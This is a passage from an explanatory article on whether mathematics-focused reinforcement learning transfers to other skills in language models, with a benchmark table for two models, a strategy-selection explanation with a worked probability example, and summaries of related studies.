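| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | 36.1% → 37.0% | 39.2% → 38.7% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

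On the planning, science and tool tests, the same training problems moved the two models in opposite directions. Some apparent transfer may also come from how researchers run the tests. Huan and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 10.7% on ACPBench, while Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. After mathematics training, their scores were almost the same, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Most of the 55-point gain in Huan and colleagues' earlier study therefore probably comes from something like answering in the expected format.

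Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to choose strategies that work in mathematics and less likely to choose others. In an idealised version of their theory, the model ends up using only the favoured strategies, in the same relative proportions as before training.

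Mathematics training can help a model in one field and harm it in another. Suppose that on a new question, a model would calculate with probability 0.5, recall a fact with probability 0.3 and eliminate wrong options with probability 0.2. Suppose also that mathematics training stops the model from recalling facts and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion. If only elimination works on this question, the model's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If only recall works, its chance of success falls from 0.3 to zero.

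Their measurements are partly consistent with this. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, so training also brought out approaches that were rare or perhaps new.

Other studies also find limited transfer. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small Qwen model on other subjects helped somewhat with science but had little effect on logic problems and puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. Its method raised the scores of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights by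 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning, though the longer run described earlier ended in decline.

Mathematics practice can plausibly teach a model to work through cases, keep track of assumptions and check a calculation, which are useful skills in science, but it can't supply scientific facts. The medical scores in the table hardly changed, which fits this, but they are weak evidence because Cheng and colleagues' version of that test didn't let the models reason before answering. Every model in these studies had learned from human text before its mathematics training, so the gains in science may come from making better use of facts that people had already written down. None of the studies tested whether a model that knew only mathematics could learn anything about chemistry or medicine from more mathematics, though the argument from Bayes' rule implies that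 it couldn't.
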